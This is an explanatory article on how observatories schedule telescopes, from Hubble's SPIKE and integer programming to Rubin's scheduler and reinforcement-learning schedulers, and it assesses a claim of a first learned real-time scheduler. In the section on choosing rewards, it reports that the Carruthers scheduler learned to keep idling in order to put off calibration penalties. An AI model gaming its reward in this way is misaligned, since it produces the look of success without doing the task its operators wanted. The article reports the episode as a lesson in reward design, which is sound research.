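### Hubble's schedule, by guesswork and repair

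Hubble circles the Earth every 96 minutes, and for part of each orbit the Earth blocks the view of most targets. In its first years, astronomers requested between 10,000 and 30,000 observations a year. Many depended on one another. For example, one observation might have to follow another by at least 90 days. A scheduling program written with conventional methods would have needed more than three weeks to plan one week of observations.

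The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore, which runs Hubble's science operations, started work on a better scheduling program, called SPIKE, in 1987. Staff began using it shortly after Hubble's launch in April 1990, according to Johnston's late-1991 progress report, *Spike*, whose subtitle begins "AI Scheduling for Hubble Space Telescope." SPIKE assigns each observation to a week, and a second program sets the order within the week.

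One early version of SPIKE used a neural network designed by Hans-Martin Adorf and Mark Johnston. Miller and Johnston describe it as a grid with a row for each group of exposures and a column for each week. Each cell is an artificial neuron that is on if the group goes into that week and off if it doesn't. Neurons for incompatible choices suppress each other. Each row also has a "guard" neuron that pushes the group into some week, because otherwise an empty schedule would count as a solution. The program picks a row at random, flips the neuron whose state conflicts most with its inputs, and repeats this until no neuron's state conflicts with its inputs.

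A neural network for scheduling a major national telescope existed 36 years before the Blanco run, but its designers calculated the strength of each connection directly from the scheduling constraints instead of training it. When Miller and Johnston wrote their account, the network had run only in tests, and people still did most of the scheduling by hand.

The network worked so well that its designers and some NASA colleagues tried to find out why. Minton, Johnston and colleagues (1990), in *Solving Large-Scale Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems Using a Heuristic Repair Method*, presented the simpler method that came out of this. A shorter account, *A Heuristic Repair Method for Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems*, explains that the neurons had little to do with the success. What mattered was that the network started from a complete but faulty schedule and kept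 fixing the faults. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same:

1. Give every observation a week, even if some of them clash.
2. Pick an observation that clashes with another.
3. Move it to the week where it would clash with the fewest others, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat until there are no clashes.

Suppose each week has room for one observation. Observation A can go in week 1 or 2, B only in week 1, and C in week 2 or 3. The first guess puts A and B in week 1 and C in week 2. The program picks A, which would have one clash in either of its weeks, and the tie-break happens to send it to week 2. A now clashes with C, so the program moves C to week 3, where it has no clash, and the schedule is complete.

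By late 1991 this method had made the network obsolete. The method couldn't remove every clash, because the institute deliberately accepted about 30 percent more observations than would fit. After a set amount of repair, SPIKE dropped observations, starting with low-priority ones, until the rest were compatible. Other observatories also adopted SPIKE. *Scheduling Discovery in the 2020s* (2019) lists the Spitzer and Chandra space telescopes and the Very Large Telescope, a European observatory in Chile.

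SPIKE weakens the universities' version of the claim, since Hubble is a national facility and SPIKE's developers called it AI. The claim still partly holds because of the word "adapted". In SPIKE's first 18 months, staff mostly used it to fill the schedule about two months in advance, and even an urgent request took at least a few days. The Blanco network responded to the last exposure every two minutes, which SPIKE did not do.

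### Solving for the whole night

Las Cumbres Observatory runs a worldwide network of robotic telescopes, including three on Cerro Tololo, where the Blanco is also located. Astronomers submit requests that give the observation's length, its priority and the times when the target is visible, and a program decides which telescope observes the target and when. The program began official operation in May 2014, according to *An Integer Linear Programming Solution to the Telescope Network Scheduling Problem* (Lampoudi, Saunders and Eastman, 2015).

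Integer linear programming represents each possible start time for each request as a variable, which is 1 if the request starts then and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the combination of ones and zeros that gives the highest total priority without breaking any rules.

Take one telescope with three free hours and four invented requests:

| Request | Priority | Length | Possible starts |
|---|---|---|---|
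| A | 5 | 2 hours | Hour 1 or 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 hour | Hour 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 hour | Hour 1 or 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 hour | Hour 3 |

Write A₁ for "A starts in hour 1," and so on. The total to maximize is

5(A₁ + A₂) + 4B₂ + 3(C₁ + C₃) + 2D₃

No request may start twice, so A₁ + A₂ ≤ 1 and C₁ + C₃ ≤ 1. The telescope can do only one thing at a time, which gives one rule for each hour:

- Hour 1: A₁ + C₁ ≤ 1
- Hour 2: A₁ + A₂ + B₂ ≤ 1
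- Hour 3: A₂ + C₃ + D₃ ≤ 1

A₁ appears in the rules for hours 1 and 2 because A takes two hours. A scheduler that always took the highest priority first would choose A and have one hour left for C, giving a total of 8. The best schedule omits A and has C, B and D in that order, giving a total of 9.

With four requests, anyone can check this by hand. For thousands, observatories use commercial software, usually Gurobi. It first solves an easier problem in which the variables can be fractions, so that half of A could start in hour 1. The best total for the easier problem can't be lower than the best total for the real one, so it sets an upper limit. In the example, that limit is 9, the same as the total for C, B, D, so no schedule can beat it.

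On a typical day in August 2014, the Las Cumbres program had 833 requests and seven available telescopes. It scheduled 650 of the requests in about 24 seconds. Its largest run that summer, with 3,864 requests, took 77 seconds. Because runs are short, the program can recompute the whole schedule when a telescope closes or an urgent request arrives. In a test in March 2026, the network returned images of a newly discovered object within 30 minutes of receiving the request, according to Las Cumbres Observatory (2026).

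The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey camera on a 1.2-meter telescope at Palomar Observatory in California, uses the same mathematics for a job much closer to the Blanco's. It photographs large areas of sky to find supernovae and other objects that change. Its predecessor's scheduler, which took the best-scoring field each time, was unpredictable and tended to move the telescope long distances between fields, and for the next survey one staff member planned every night by hand.

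Bellm, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility*, describe the replacement. Before the night begins, it divides the hours of darkness into half-hour blocks and assigns fields and a filter to each. A second calculation then finds the quickest route through the fields in each block. The value of an exposure is the volume of space in which it could reveal a supernova:

value = 10^(0.6 × (m − 21))

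Here m is the magnitude of the faintest object the exposure can detect. An exposure that goes one magnitude deeper can detect a supernova of a given brightness about 1.6 times farther away, and so in about four times the volume.

Bellm and colleagues simulated a month of observing with this scheduler and with a "greedy" one that always took the best next exposure. Both took about the same number of exposures per hour, but planning the whole night gave 9 percent more value, and the median airmass was 1.11 instead of 1.20. The bigger difference was in fields that needed several visits in one night. In the main public survey, the greedy scheduler completed 64 percent of the sequences it began, while the whole-night scheduler completed 81 percent. When the greedy scheduler started a sequence, it could not take into account whether there would be a good time to finish it.

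The Blanco network also chooses one exposure at a time, although obstac's tendency to favor fields about to set gives it a crude substitute for planning ahead. But it does respond to the seeing. In 2019, the Zwicky scheduler reassigned missed observations at the start of each block but did not avoid cloud or adjust to blurrier images.

The Zwicky scheduler also had a learned part, a model that Bellm and colleagues trained on past images to predict sky brightness. The scheduler used its predictions to help calculate the value of each exposure. But it still made the decision using a formula and written rules, so it isn't a learned scheduler in the sense that Hur and colleagues mean.

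Some new schedulers still use integer programming. *AstroQ* (2025) divided 50 nights on a spectrograph at the Keck Observatory in Hawaii into 5,780 five-minute slots and found a provably optimal plan on a desktop computer.

### Rubin's scheduler

The closest rival to the Blanco network is the Feature Based Scheduler, a program at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory on the next mountain. It picks a new target every 30 seconds, all night, from roughly 1,500 pointings. Rubin has an 8.4-meter mirror and a camera that covers three times as much sky as the Blanco's, and it will take about two million exposures over ten years for its Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST).

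The Las Cumbres method is a poor fit for Rubin because Rubin spends only half a minute on each target. *A Framework for Telescope Schedulers* (Naghib, Yoachim and colleagues, 2018) explains that integer programming works best when slews are short compared with the observations. A plan for the whole night is also hard to revise once clouds arrive. The paper proposes a scheduler that needs only current conditions and a record of past visits, so it can carry on after any interruption.

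*Scheduling the LSST*, by Jones, Yoachim and colleagues, describes the version that now runs the telescope. It repeatedly takes in the latest data on the observatory and the sky, chooses an observation, and records what the camera took. To choose, it first rules out parts of the sky, including everything within 30 degrees of the Moon and areas around Venus, Mars and Jupiter. It avoids the Moon because moonlight can trip the camera's high voltage, which takes more than half an hour to reset.

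It then scores what is left. The score is a weighted sum of separate terms, and for the bulk of the survey three of them matter most:

- Depth compares the faintest object the telescope could detect there now with the best possible under a dark sky.
- Slew time favors targets that the telescope can reach quickly.
- Coverage compares the number of visits a place should have had with the number it has received.

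Here is an invented example with two fields, in which each term runs from 0 to 1:

| Field | Depth | Slew | Coverage | Score with equal weights | Score with slew counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, often visited | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Distant, neglected | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

With equal weights, the telescope goes to the neglected field, but if slew time counts three times as much, it stays nearby. The weights therefore determine what kind of survey the telescope carries out, even when the terms stay the same.

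The full survey needs more than one such sum because it has several jobs. It has to visit the same area twice in a night to catch asteroids, return regularly to five small fields for deeper images, and respond to alerts from gravitational-wave detectors. The scheduler ranks these jobs in about ten tiers. It moves to a lower tier only if there is nothing to observe in the tiers above, and it chooses between jobs in the same tier by score.

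Rubin's scheduler works much like the Blanco network. Both programs take in current conditions, rule out some targets, score the rest and choose the one with the highest score. They also share many inputs. The main difference is how they calculate the score. Rubin's is a sum of terms that people designed, while the Blanco's comes from a network trained to match obstac's choices.

A scheduler that adds up named terms is easier to fix than a neural network. During early tests in 2025, Rubin's telescope finished a sequence of exposures and then unexpectedly slewed to an unrelated field. The control software had saved the scheduler's internal state for only every other decision, but the team reproduced the move after several hours. The cause was a filter missing from the settings for the slew term. The Blanco team could rerun a strange decision in the same way, but it couldn't trace the decision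 to a single wrong entry among the network's weights.

Rubin has also had trouble with setting fields. In November 2025 it searched for the source of a possible gravitational-wave signal, and the area was so large that parts of it set before the telescope came back with the next filter. The team added a rule to observe such areas in smaller pieces, in an order that follows the sky's rotation. A network that drifts toward setting fields, as the Blanco's did in simulation, has to be retrained or given an outside rule.

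Rubin's staff first used the scheduler on a small auxiliary telescope in early 2022. In 2025 it started on the main telescope with short lists of fields, then took over a trial survey of about 3,000 square degrees at the end of April. It chose more than 20,000 science exposures between May and September, and almost 50,000 more from October into 2026. Rubin Observatory was installing the settings for its ten-year survey during the week of the Blanco run. It announced the start of the survey on 30 June, six days after the network's half-night (Rubin Observatory, 2026).

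This contradicts most of the universities' version. More than a year before the Blanco run, a program was already planning observations on a national facility and adapting them to conditions. People may disagree about whether it counts as AI, but "artificial intelligence" is the first keyword on Naghib and colleagues' paper. The Blanco team knew this work well, since team member Eric Neilsen also co-wrote *Scheduling the LSST*.

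### Had Rubin's scheduler learned its weights?

The paper's claim depends on the word "learned," so the origin of Rubin's weights matters. Naghib and colleagues did teach a program to set them, in simulation. Their scheduler calculated a cost for each target from five terms and chose the lowest:

cost = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + θ₄Φ₄ + θ₅Φ₅

Each Φ is a term that astronomers had designed, and each θ is its weight. The weights started out equal, and a form of reinforcement learning called temporal-difference learning adjusted them after every simulated exposure:

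new θⱼ = old θⱼ + α × (outcome − prediction) × Φⱼ

The prediction is the cost the scheduler had calculated for the situation it was in. The outcome is the penalty it received, in slew time and airmass, plus 0.9 times the cost it now predicted for the next step. If the outcome was worse than the prediction, the weights of the terms that had been large went up. The factor α kept each change small.

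The weights settled after about 3,000 decisions, which took 40 minutes on a personal computer:

| Term | Weight at the start | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the target | 5 | 8.18 |
| Repeat visits in the same night | 5 | 1.04 |
| Even coverage | 5 | 3.26 |
| Expected image quality | 5 | 7.59 |
| Closeness to the field's highest point | 5 | 1.13 |

The result fits the penalty, which counted only slew time and airmass. The two weights that rose were those for travel time and image quality, which depends on airmass. The penalty didn't count missed repeat visits, so the weight for repeat visits fell to about a fifth of its starting value, although Rubin needs them to find asteroids. Naghib and colleagues acknowledge that some of the survey's goals can't be scored one exposure at a time. For those goals, they instead tried an evolutionary search that generated sets of weights,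 ran each through ten simulated nights, and kept the best.

This was a learned scheduler for a national telescope, eight years before the Blanco's, but it ran only in simulation. The scheduler that Rubin used for real observations shares its design. Jones and colleagues describe a long process in which people chose the settings by comparing more than 1,000 simulated surveys, with advice from a committee of astronomers. If Rubin had used learned weights in 2025, the Blanco paper's claim would be in doubt, but the published account doesn't mention any.

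Hur and colleagues cite the earlier study and fairly describe it as a way to find the best weights for terms that experts had designed. Their own network started without such terms and learned from real nights instead of simulated penalties.

### A network that sent its own requests

Trained networks had also picked targets for real telescopes before 2026. The Zwicky Transient Facility's public survey produces more than 100,000 alerts a night, one for each apparent change in the sky. Filters with written rules reduce these to about 50 candidates, of which about seven are new supernovae or similar events bright enough for the project's Bright Transient Survey. For years, astronomers looked through the candidates every day and requested a spectrum of each promising one to find out what kind of explosion it was.

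*The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot* (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to take over that job. For each alert, BTSbot receives three small images (the new one, an older one, and the difference between them) and 25 numbers, such as how long ago the object appeared. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the object is to be a bright transient. The training set held about 840,000 alerts from nearly 20,000 objects. Some of the negative examples were candidates the astronomers had passed over, so BTSbot, like the Blanco network, learned partly from recorded decisions.

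When the score is high enough and other conditions are met, BTSbot requests a spectrum without human approval. The request usually goes to a robotic spectrograph on a 1.5-meter telescope at Palomar. In October 2023 it selected 296 objects, and 93 percent were real transients outside our galaxy. On average it was about an hour faster than the astronomers. One supernova, SN 2023tyk, went from first detection to a published classification with no human action, which Rehemtulla and colleagues describe as a first.

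After that, Northwestern's headline about the "first AI-driven telescope" is hard to defend, especially since Rehemtulla and Miller both worked there. But BTSbot wasn't a scheduler. It assessed one object at a time and decided whether a telescope should observe it. It didn't compare that object with other possible targets, choose a filter, or plan the next slew.

### What remains of the claim

| System | On the sky since | Source of the decision rule | When it chooses | Telescope |
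|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIKE | 1990 | Written constraints | Weeks or months ahead | Hubble, 2.4 m |
| obstac | 2013 | Astronomers' rules | Before each exposure | Blanco, 4 m |
| Las Cumbres | 2014 | Priorities and written constraints | Whenever conditions or requests change | Network, up to 2 m |
| Zwicky Transient Facility | 2018 | A formula and written constraints | Mostly before nightfall | Palomar, 1.2 m |
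| BTSbot | 2023 | Trained network | As alerts arrive, but only requests targets | Palomar, 1.5 m |
| Feature Based Scheduler | 2022, main telescope 2025 | Weighted terms that people tuned | Before each observation | Rubin, 8.4 m |
| Blanco network | 2026 | Trained network | Before each exposure | Blanco, 4 m |

None of the earlier systems matches the paper's whole description, so on this record the claim by Hur and colleagues holds. But it needs all of its main qualifiers. Without "learned," the claim would be false, because obstac scheduled observations on the same telescope 13 years earlier, and Rubin's scheduler does so on a larger one. Without "real-world, real-time," it would also be false, because Naghib and colleagues had a learned scheduler in 2018. The telescope's size and national status matter because researchers have tested this kind of system on smaller telescopes. BTSbot is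 one example, and in China a language-model system called StarWhisper had been planning observations for small telescopes.

"Learned" is the most important of the three qualifiers, and the headline and the releases left it out of their claims to a first. It describes where the rule came from, not what the telescope could do. In 2018, a program at the Blanco was already choosing each field and filter in response to the sky, much as the network did in 2026.

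## Can a learned scheduler do better than the rules it copied?

A learned scheduler could do better than the rules it copied, but copying alone gives no reason to expect it. Hur and colleagues used a loss that is lowest when the network reproduces obstac's choices, so a perfect copy would do exactly as well as obstac. Even if a different field would have been better for the survey, training lowers that field's score because obstac didn't choose it.

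A network trained to copy an expert sometimes outperforms it. If a tired observer picks the right field nine times out of ten and a random one the tenth time, a network that always takes the most probable choice will avoid the random picks. But obstac was a program, so it made few such errors for the network to remove. The network's shorter slews probably made it do worse than obstac over whole nights, though they looked like an improvement in single decisions.

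A scheduler designed to improve on obstac has to train on the results of its choices. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the Blanco team plans to try it next.

### Learning from results

*Reinforcement learning* (Yatawatta 2024), an introduction for astronomers, describes training as a loop. The program receives the current state, picks an action, and gets back a new state and a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The loop repeats until the end of an episode, which for a telescope might be one night. The goal is to collect the most total reward, so an action with a small reward can still be the best one if it leads to larger rewards later.

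Later rewards are less certain, so they usually count for less. For each step into the future, the program multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward keeps 90 percent of its value if it is one step away and 35 percent if it is ten steps away.

One common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is the total discounted reward the program can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each attempt, it corrects the estimate:

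new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + μ × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, and μ, the learning rate, sets how far each attempt moves the estimate.

Take the earlier example of two fields that compete for one slot tonight and one next month. The eastern field offers a t_eff of 1.0 tonight or 0.8 next month, and the western one offers 0.5 tonight or nothing. Let the reward be t_eff, with γ at 0.9 and μ at 0.5, and start all the estimates at zero. In each round, the program tries both orders once in a simulator:

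| Round | Q of observing east tonight | Q of observing west tonight | Q of observing east next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| After many rounds | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.80 |

In round 2, for example, observing the western field earns 0.5 and leads to a state whose best estimate is 0.40. The target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.86. The old estimate was 0.25, and moving it halfway to the target raises it to about 0.56.

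For the first three rounds, the eastern field has the higher estimate because it would give the better image tonight. In the fourth, the western field has the higher estimate because that estimate now includes the value of exposing the eastern field next month. The program has learned to favor setting fields, which obstac does through a hand-written rule.

But the result depends on the discount. With γ at 0.5, the western field's value would settle at 0.90, and the program would choose the eastern one. The result also depends on exploration. If the program had always taken the action with the highest estimate, it would have chosen the eastern field from round 2 onward and never corrected its mistake. A common remedy is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Random actions waste telescope time, so researchers do most of this training in simulators.

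A table works for two fields, but the Blanco network has 30,400 possible actions and a practically endless number of states. For problems that large, a neural network estimates the values or learns the policy directly.

Q-learning might also correct the network's bias against long slews. The copied policy split the probability of a long slew among hundreds of distant patches, so a nearby patch nearly always ranked first. Q-learning instead gives each patch a value, and the values don't have to add up to one. If each of 400 distant patches has a value of 20 over the rest of the night, and staying nearby has a value of 18, the telescope moves.

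### What it has achieved so far

In an early test, Terranova, Nord and colleagues trained a network on 309,599 simulated observations from the Stone Edge Observatory in California, with a reward based on t_eff (*Self-Driving Telescopes*, 2023). Eric Neilsen, who later worked on the Blanco network, advised them. On test data, the network's choices earned an average of 87 ± 6 percent of the best reward available in each situation, while random choices earned 39 ± 12 percent. An early version earned only 36 percent, which rose to 77 percent after the team rescaled the inputs and put the rewards in different situations on a common scale.

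The network never ran on a telescope, and the simulated data didn't include weather. The score is also a poor measure of planning, because it compares each choice with the best immediate reward. A program that took the highest t_eff every time would score 100 percent. The discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten exposures away counted for only 11 percent as much as an immediate one.

A later simulation shows the benefit of looking ahead more clearly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMR*, trained a scheduler for a single-dish radio telescope at Urumqi, in western China. They compared it with a greedy program that also looked one step ahead, which they tuned for its best performance. In two-hour sessions, the two spent 77 and 76 percent of the time on targets. Over 24 hours, the learned scheduler reached 86 percent and the greedy one 78 percent, a difference the team puts at about 1.7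 hours of observing a day.

Part of the gain came from unwinding the telescope's cables less often. In the simulation, the telescope could turn only 270 degrees in total before it had to stop and unwind them. The learned scheduler reduced these stops by changing instrument settings more often than the greedy one did, although each change took about two minutes. The Blanco network failed to make this kind of trade when it avoided long slews.

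Follow-up observations are a different problem, because nobody knows the targets in advance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Online Resource-Constrained Scheduling for Follow-Up Observation in Astronomy*, simulated an array of telescopes that receives requests during the night. Their program, ROARS, starts with a first-come, first-served schedule and repeatedly moves one observation to a new place. The reward is the reduction in "slowdown," which for each observation is

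slowdown = (finish time − requested start time) / exposure time

An observation that starts on time has a slowdown of 1. Over a thousand simulated cases, ROARS averaged a slowdown of 7.34, and the best of five simple rules averaged 15.49. For a ten-minute exposure, those are waits of about 63 and 145 minutes. ROARS also did slightly better than a program that knew every request in advance, which scored 7.82, but that program only sorted the requests by length, so its score is far from a limit on what is possible. The team also tried Gurobi and CBC, two optimization programs that could have found such a limit, but the problem was intractable for both.

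Three other learned schedulers have controlled or planned observations on real instruments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Scheduling of Ground-based Astronomical Observations* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pointer network, which builds a schedule by picking one target at a time from a list. In simulation, it beat both manual scheduling and a greedy program. The team then tested it on a pair of telescopes at the Muztaga observatory in western China, and they report 45.8 percent more total signal-to-noise and 24.1 percent more completed tasks than the alternative under the same conditions.

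The second figure is uncertain because, in a caption to the dual-telescope plans, Cao and colleagues give 24.1 percent as the gain in reward over the greedy program and 33.9 percent as the gain in completed tasks. Some of the extra signal came from observing more targets. The gain per target is about 17 percent if the number of targets rose by 24.1 percent, and about 9 percent if it rose by 33.9 percent. Still, a learned scheduler had produced plans for real telescopes by 2025, which is another reason the Blanco team's claim to be first needs the qualifier "leadership-class national observatory."

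The second real instrument is a 12-meter radio dish in Bangkok, near an airport with more than a thousand flights a day. Puangragsa, Sahavisit and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Radio Telescope Control and Scheduling*, trained a network to survey the sky while avoiding aircraft and satellites, whose radio signals spoil the data. The simulator used a week of recorded flights and randomly varied the load on the motors to imitate gusts of wind and changes in friction. When the team moved the network from the simulator to the real dish, its median coverage fell by only 1 percent. Its mean coverage was 72.7 percent higher than that of a similar network without memory, but this comparison doesn't show how it would do against a conventional scheduler.

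The third example is NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, which was launched into space in September 2025 to study the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. To keep its camera calibrated, it also has to observe stars of known brightness through different filters. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes the learned scheduler that chooses those stars and fits the observations around the rest of the mission's work. The scheduler has been the default since launch.

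A two-month plan involves about 900 decisions and 321 candidate stars. At any moment, a mask rules out around 90 percent of the options, including those that would overheat the spacecraft or drain its battery. Training takes about five hours. The software then generates 50 complete schedules and keeps the one with the lowest cost, a measure of the expected calibration error:

| Planning period | Learned scheduler | Best simple method | Reduction in cost |
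|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 256.98 | 268.03 | 4% |
| Two months | 189.94 | 252.64 | 25% |

The two-month plan also left more time for the main mission, because it spent 31 percent of the period on stars instead of 37 percent. The comparison used simulated measurements, not calibration results from orbit, and the team wrote the simple methods itself.

Zhang and colleagues retrain the network when the mission's needs change, rather than expecting one network to handle everything. In a test before launch, a planned maneuver moved by three days, which made the existing schedule useless. The science team had twelve hours to replace it, and the software did so in six. Two groups of people check every schedule before it goes to the spacecraft, so the system doesn't contradict the Blanco team's claim, which is about choosing targets in real time.

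The Carruthers software also has an advantage over any scheduler on a mountain, because there are no clouds in space. The spacecraft's position, the visible stars and the power limits are all predictable weeks ahead, so a plan that works in the simulator should work in orbit.

Together, the studies are good evidence that reinforcement learning can beat simple rules, but none of them tested a learned scheduler against a program as refined as obstac. Obstac already accounted for moonlight, slew time and fields that were about to set, and the survey's scientists had adjusted it for six seasons. Some of the learned schedulers' advantage over greedy programs may come simply from planning ahead, since the Zwicky scheduler achieved a similar kind of gain with integer programming and no learned policy.

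### Alternatives to the archived nights

Hur and colleagues plan to train their next scheduler on archived nights plus "counterfactual trajectories," which are sequences of choices that obstac could have made but didn't. They give only an outline of the plan, but with the tools they already have, it could work like this:

1. Start from a recorded situation, such as one in the middle of a night in 2016.
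2. Replace obstac's choice with a different field or filter.
3. Use the simulator to move the telescope, advance the clock and update the list of unfinished fields.
4. Estimate the new exposure's t_eff from what the camera measured around that time.
5. Continue for several more exposures, and train on the whole sequence.

In the invented example from December, obstac chose field H over field E, even though E offered a better image. A counterfactual sequence would give E an estimated reward and then continue, to show whether the telescope could still observe H before H sank too low. If it could, observing E first might be the better order. If it couldn't, the network would learn the reason for choosing H first.

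The plan also deals with the compounding errors of a copied policy. By training on situations that its own choices create, the scheduler can learn what to do when its fields are getting low in the sky. It doesn't need examples from obstac for this, because the falling t_eff lowers the reward for staying on those fields.

The team intends to keep these alternatives close to the recorded nights, mainly because it can't try every possibility. With 30,400 actions, there are more than 900 million possible pairs of consecutive choices and about 28 trillion sequences of three. The mask removes many of them, but most of the rest are bad, such as pointing near the horizon or swinging back and forth across the sky. Obstac's schedules are a sensible place to start the search.

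The estimates of t_eff are also more reliable near the recorded pointings, because the camera measured clouds only there and the team has checked its formulas only on fields at similar heights.

Errors in the estimates matter more in training than they did in the earlier comparison of schedules, where the team could average them over thousands of exposures. A scheduler that learns to pick the highest estimated reward will favor fields whose estimates happen to be too high. The estimates have a scatter of 0.064. If 100 equally good fields had independent errors of that size, the highest estimate would be too high by about 0.16 on average, roughly a quarter of a typical t_eff. The effect should be smaller in practice, because the seeing affects every field and the errors at any one moment are therefore partly shared. But each unusual alternative the team adds gives the scheduler another chance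 to pick an option because its estimate is too high.

The current formulas make an error of this kind by treating any dimming below 0.2 magnitudes as clear sky. If air dims blue light by 0.2 magnitudes per unit of airmass, a field at airmass 1.4 is 0.08 magnitudes dimmer than it would be overhead. This should reduce its t_eff by 14 percent, but on a clear night the formula makes no deduction for it. The formula still penalizes low fields for blur and sky brightness, but the total penalty is too small. A network trained on this reward could learn to point a little too low, which is the fault the team wants to correct.

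Staying near the archive limits what the scheduler can learn. It could learn a better order for the fields obstac observed on a given night, or a better moment for a long slew. It probably wouldn't find a completely different way to cover the map over a season, because following one would take it far from any recorded night. It also couldn't learn to look for gaps in the clouds, since the estimates assume that clouds dim the whole sky equally.

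### Choosing the reward

The hardest part may be deciding what to reward. Ting (2025) points out in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* that reinforcement learning needs an explicit, numerical definition of success. A scheduler trained this way follows only the priorities that someone has turned into numbers. Imitation avoided this problem because the survey scientists' priorities were already built into obstac's choices.

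The obvious reward is t_eff, which the team can already estimate, but it would make a poor survey on its own. Suppose there is time for four exposures. Field A is overhead and gets a t_eff of 1.0 each time, while field B is lower and gets 0.6:

| Schedule | Field A | Field B | Total t_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exposures of A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Two exposures of each | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The first schedule gets 25 percent more reward, but it leaves half the map empty and makes the survey only 0.38 magnitudes deeper in field A. The mask would eventually stop the repeats, because each field needs a limited number of visits. But if bad weather ended the season early, field B might never be observed.

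One fix is to count t_eff only up to a target for each field. With a target of 2.0, the first schedule scores 2.0 and the second scores 3.2, so the scheduler would favor covering both fields. People still have to choose the target, which determines how much depth to give up for area, and different science projects might need different targets.

Filter balance is harder to reward because the consequences come later. A scheduler that looked far enough ahead could learn to save dark hours for the g filter, since a g exposure taken at full Moon brings almost no reward. But with 116 exposures a night and a discount of 0.99 per exposure, the value that Huang and colleagues used, a reward two weeks away shrinks to less than a ten-millionth of its value. The team could raise the discount factor, but the training algorithm would then have to identify which of more than a thousand choices led to the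 reward. The team could instead add a bonus for g and r exposures under a dark sky, but that would nearly reproduce obstac's filter rule.

Some targets also lose their value if the telescope waits, but t_eff doesn't measure that loss. An image of a fading supernova has the same t_eff as an equally sharp image of the same spot a few months later, when the supernova is no longer visible. ROARS rewards speed instead, but the scheduler gains more by hurrying short observations, because a 20-minute wait gives a one-minute exposure a slowdown of 21 and a 20-minute exposure a slowdown of only 2. The formula also gives every observation the same weight, although astronomers assign priorities to their targets, so a long exposure of a rare explosion could wait behind several routine short ones.

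Adding terms to the reward means deciding how much of one goal to give up for another. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty for pointing near satellites, their scheduler spent 88 percent of its observing time in directions with few satellites, compared with 74 percent for the greedy program. The share of the day it spent on targets fell from 86 to 83 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how badly satellites damage the data, which the simulation didn't model in detail.

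A reward can also go wrong in ways its designers don't expect. On the Carruthers mission, Zhang and colleagues first tried a reward made up only of penalties for calibration error. The scheduler learned to repeatedly choose its shortest action, doing nothing for 30 seconds, because this put off the next penalty for as many decisions as possible. The team fixed the problem by rewarding improvements instead and adding a small penalty for doing nothing. They also multiplied the improvements by a factor that rises from 1 to 30 over the planning period, because later improvements tend to be smaller.

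That failure was easy to spot because an idle spacecraft produces an empty schedule. A telescope that neglects one corner of the map, or spends too many dark hours on the z filter, would be harder to catch because it would still have a full schedule every night. Hur and colleagues say they will give more weight to even depth and filter balance, but they haven't published a reward function that does this.

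### What a gain would be worth

According to Hur and colleagues, a 10 percent increase in t_eff is equivalent to roughly 10 percent more observing time, because the survey reaches the same depth that much sooner. The Dark Energy Survey used the equivalent of 577 full nights. If supernova observations took about 30 percent of the first five seasons, the wide survey had around 420 of those nights. With 10 percent more t_eff per exposure, it would have needed about 38 fewer nights, a saving equal to most of the survey's 52-night sixth season.

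The same gain across all the time NOIRLab awarded on the Blanco for the first half of 2026 would equal about six extra nights. That would cover a fifth of the time astronomers requested and didn't get. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because many Blanco observers have short target lists, which leave a scheduler little to improve.

The network's t_eff on past nights was 6.9 percent below obstac's, so it needs to improve by more than 7 percent to match obstac and by about 18 percent to beat it by 10 percent. Hur and colleagues don't estimate how much better than obstac any schedule could be, so a 10 percent gain over obstac may not be possible.

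Demand for telescope time is likely to grow because of the Rubin Observatory. Rubin's software compares each new image with an older one and, within about two minutes, sends out a public alert for everything that has changed. It issued 800,000 alerts on 24 February 2026, the first night it sent any, and may eventually issue 7 million a night (Groff and Suter, 2026, *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*). Other telescopes will need to observe many of the objects before they fade.

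Most alerts won't need follow-up, because they come from known variable stars, asteroids and other familiar objects. Automated services called brokers sort them before astronomers choose what to observe. In the Zwicky survey, about seven alerts in every 100,000 led to a new supernova or similar event bright enough for its follow-up program. At that rate, 7 million alerts a night would produce about 490 targets, while the Blanco can take only about 300 exposures on a long, clear night. The real proportion will differ because Rubin detects much fainter objects.

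A 10 percent gain would add the equivalent of 30 exposures to such a night. That would help, but choosing which alerts to follow would matter far more, and following each one takes time from a survey. Astronomers will have to decide how many survey exposures a new supernova is worth before a scheduler can learn to choose which alerts to follow.

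## Can language models run a telescope?

Language models can do parts of the job, with other software doing most of the calculations. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. It becomes an agent when programmers let it call tools, such as those that check the weather or send commands to a telescope.

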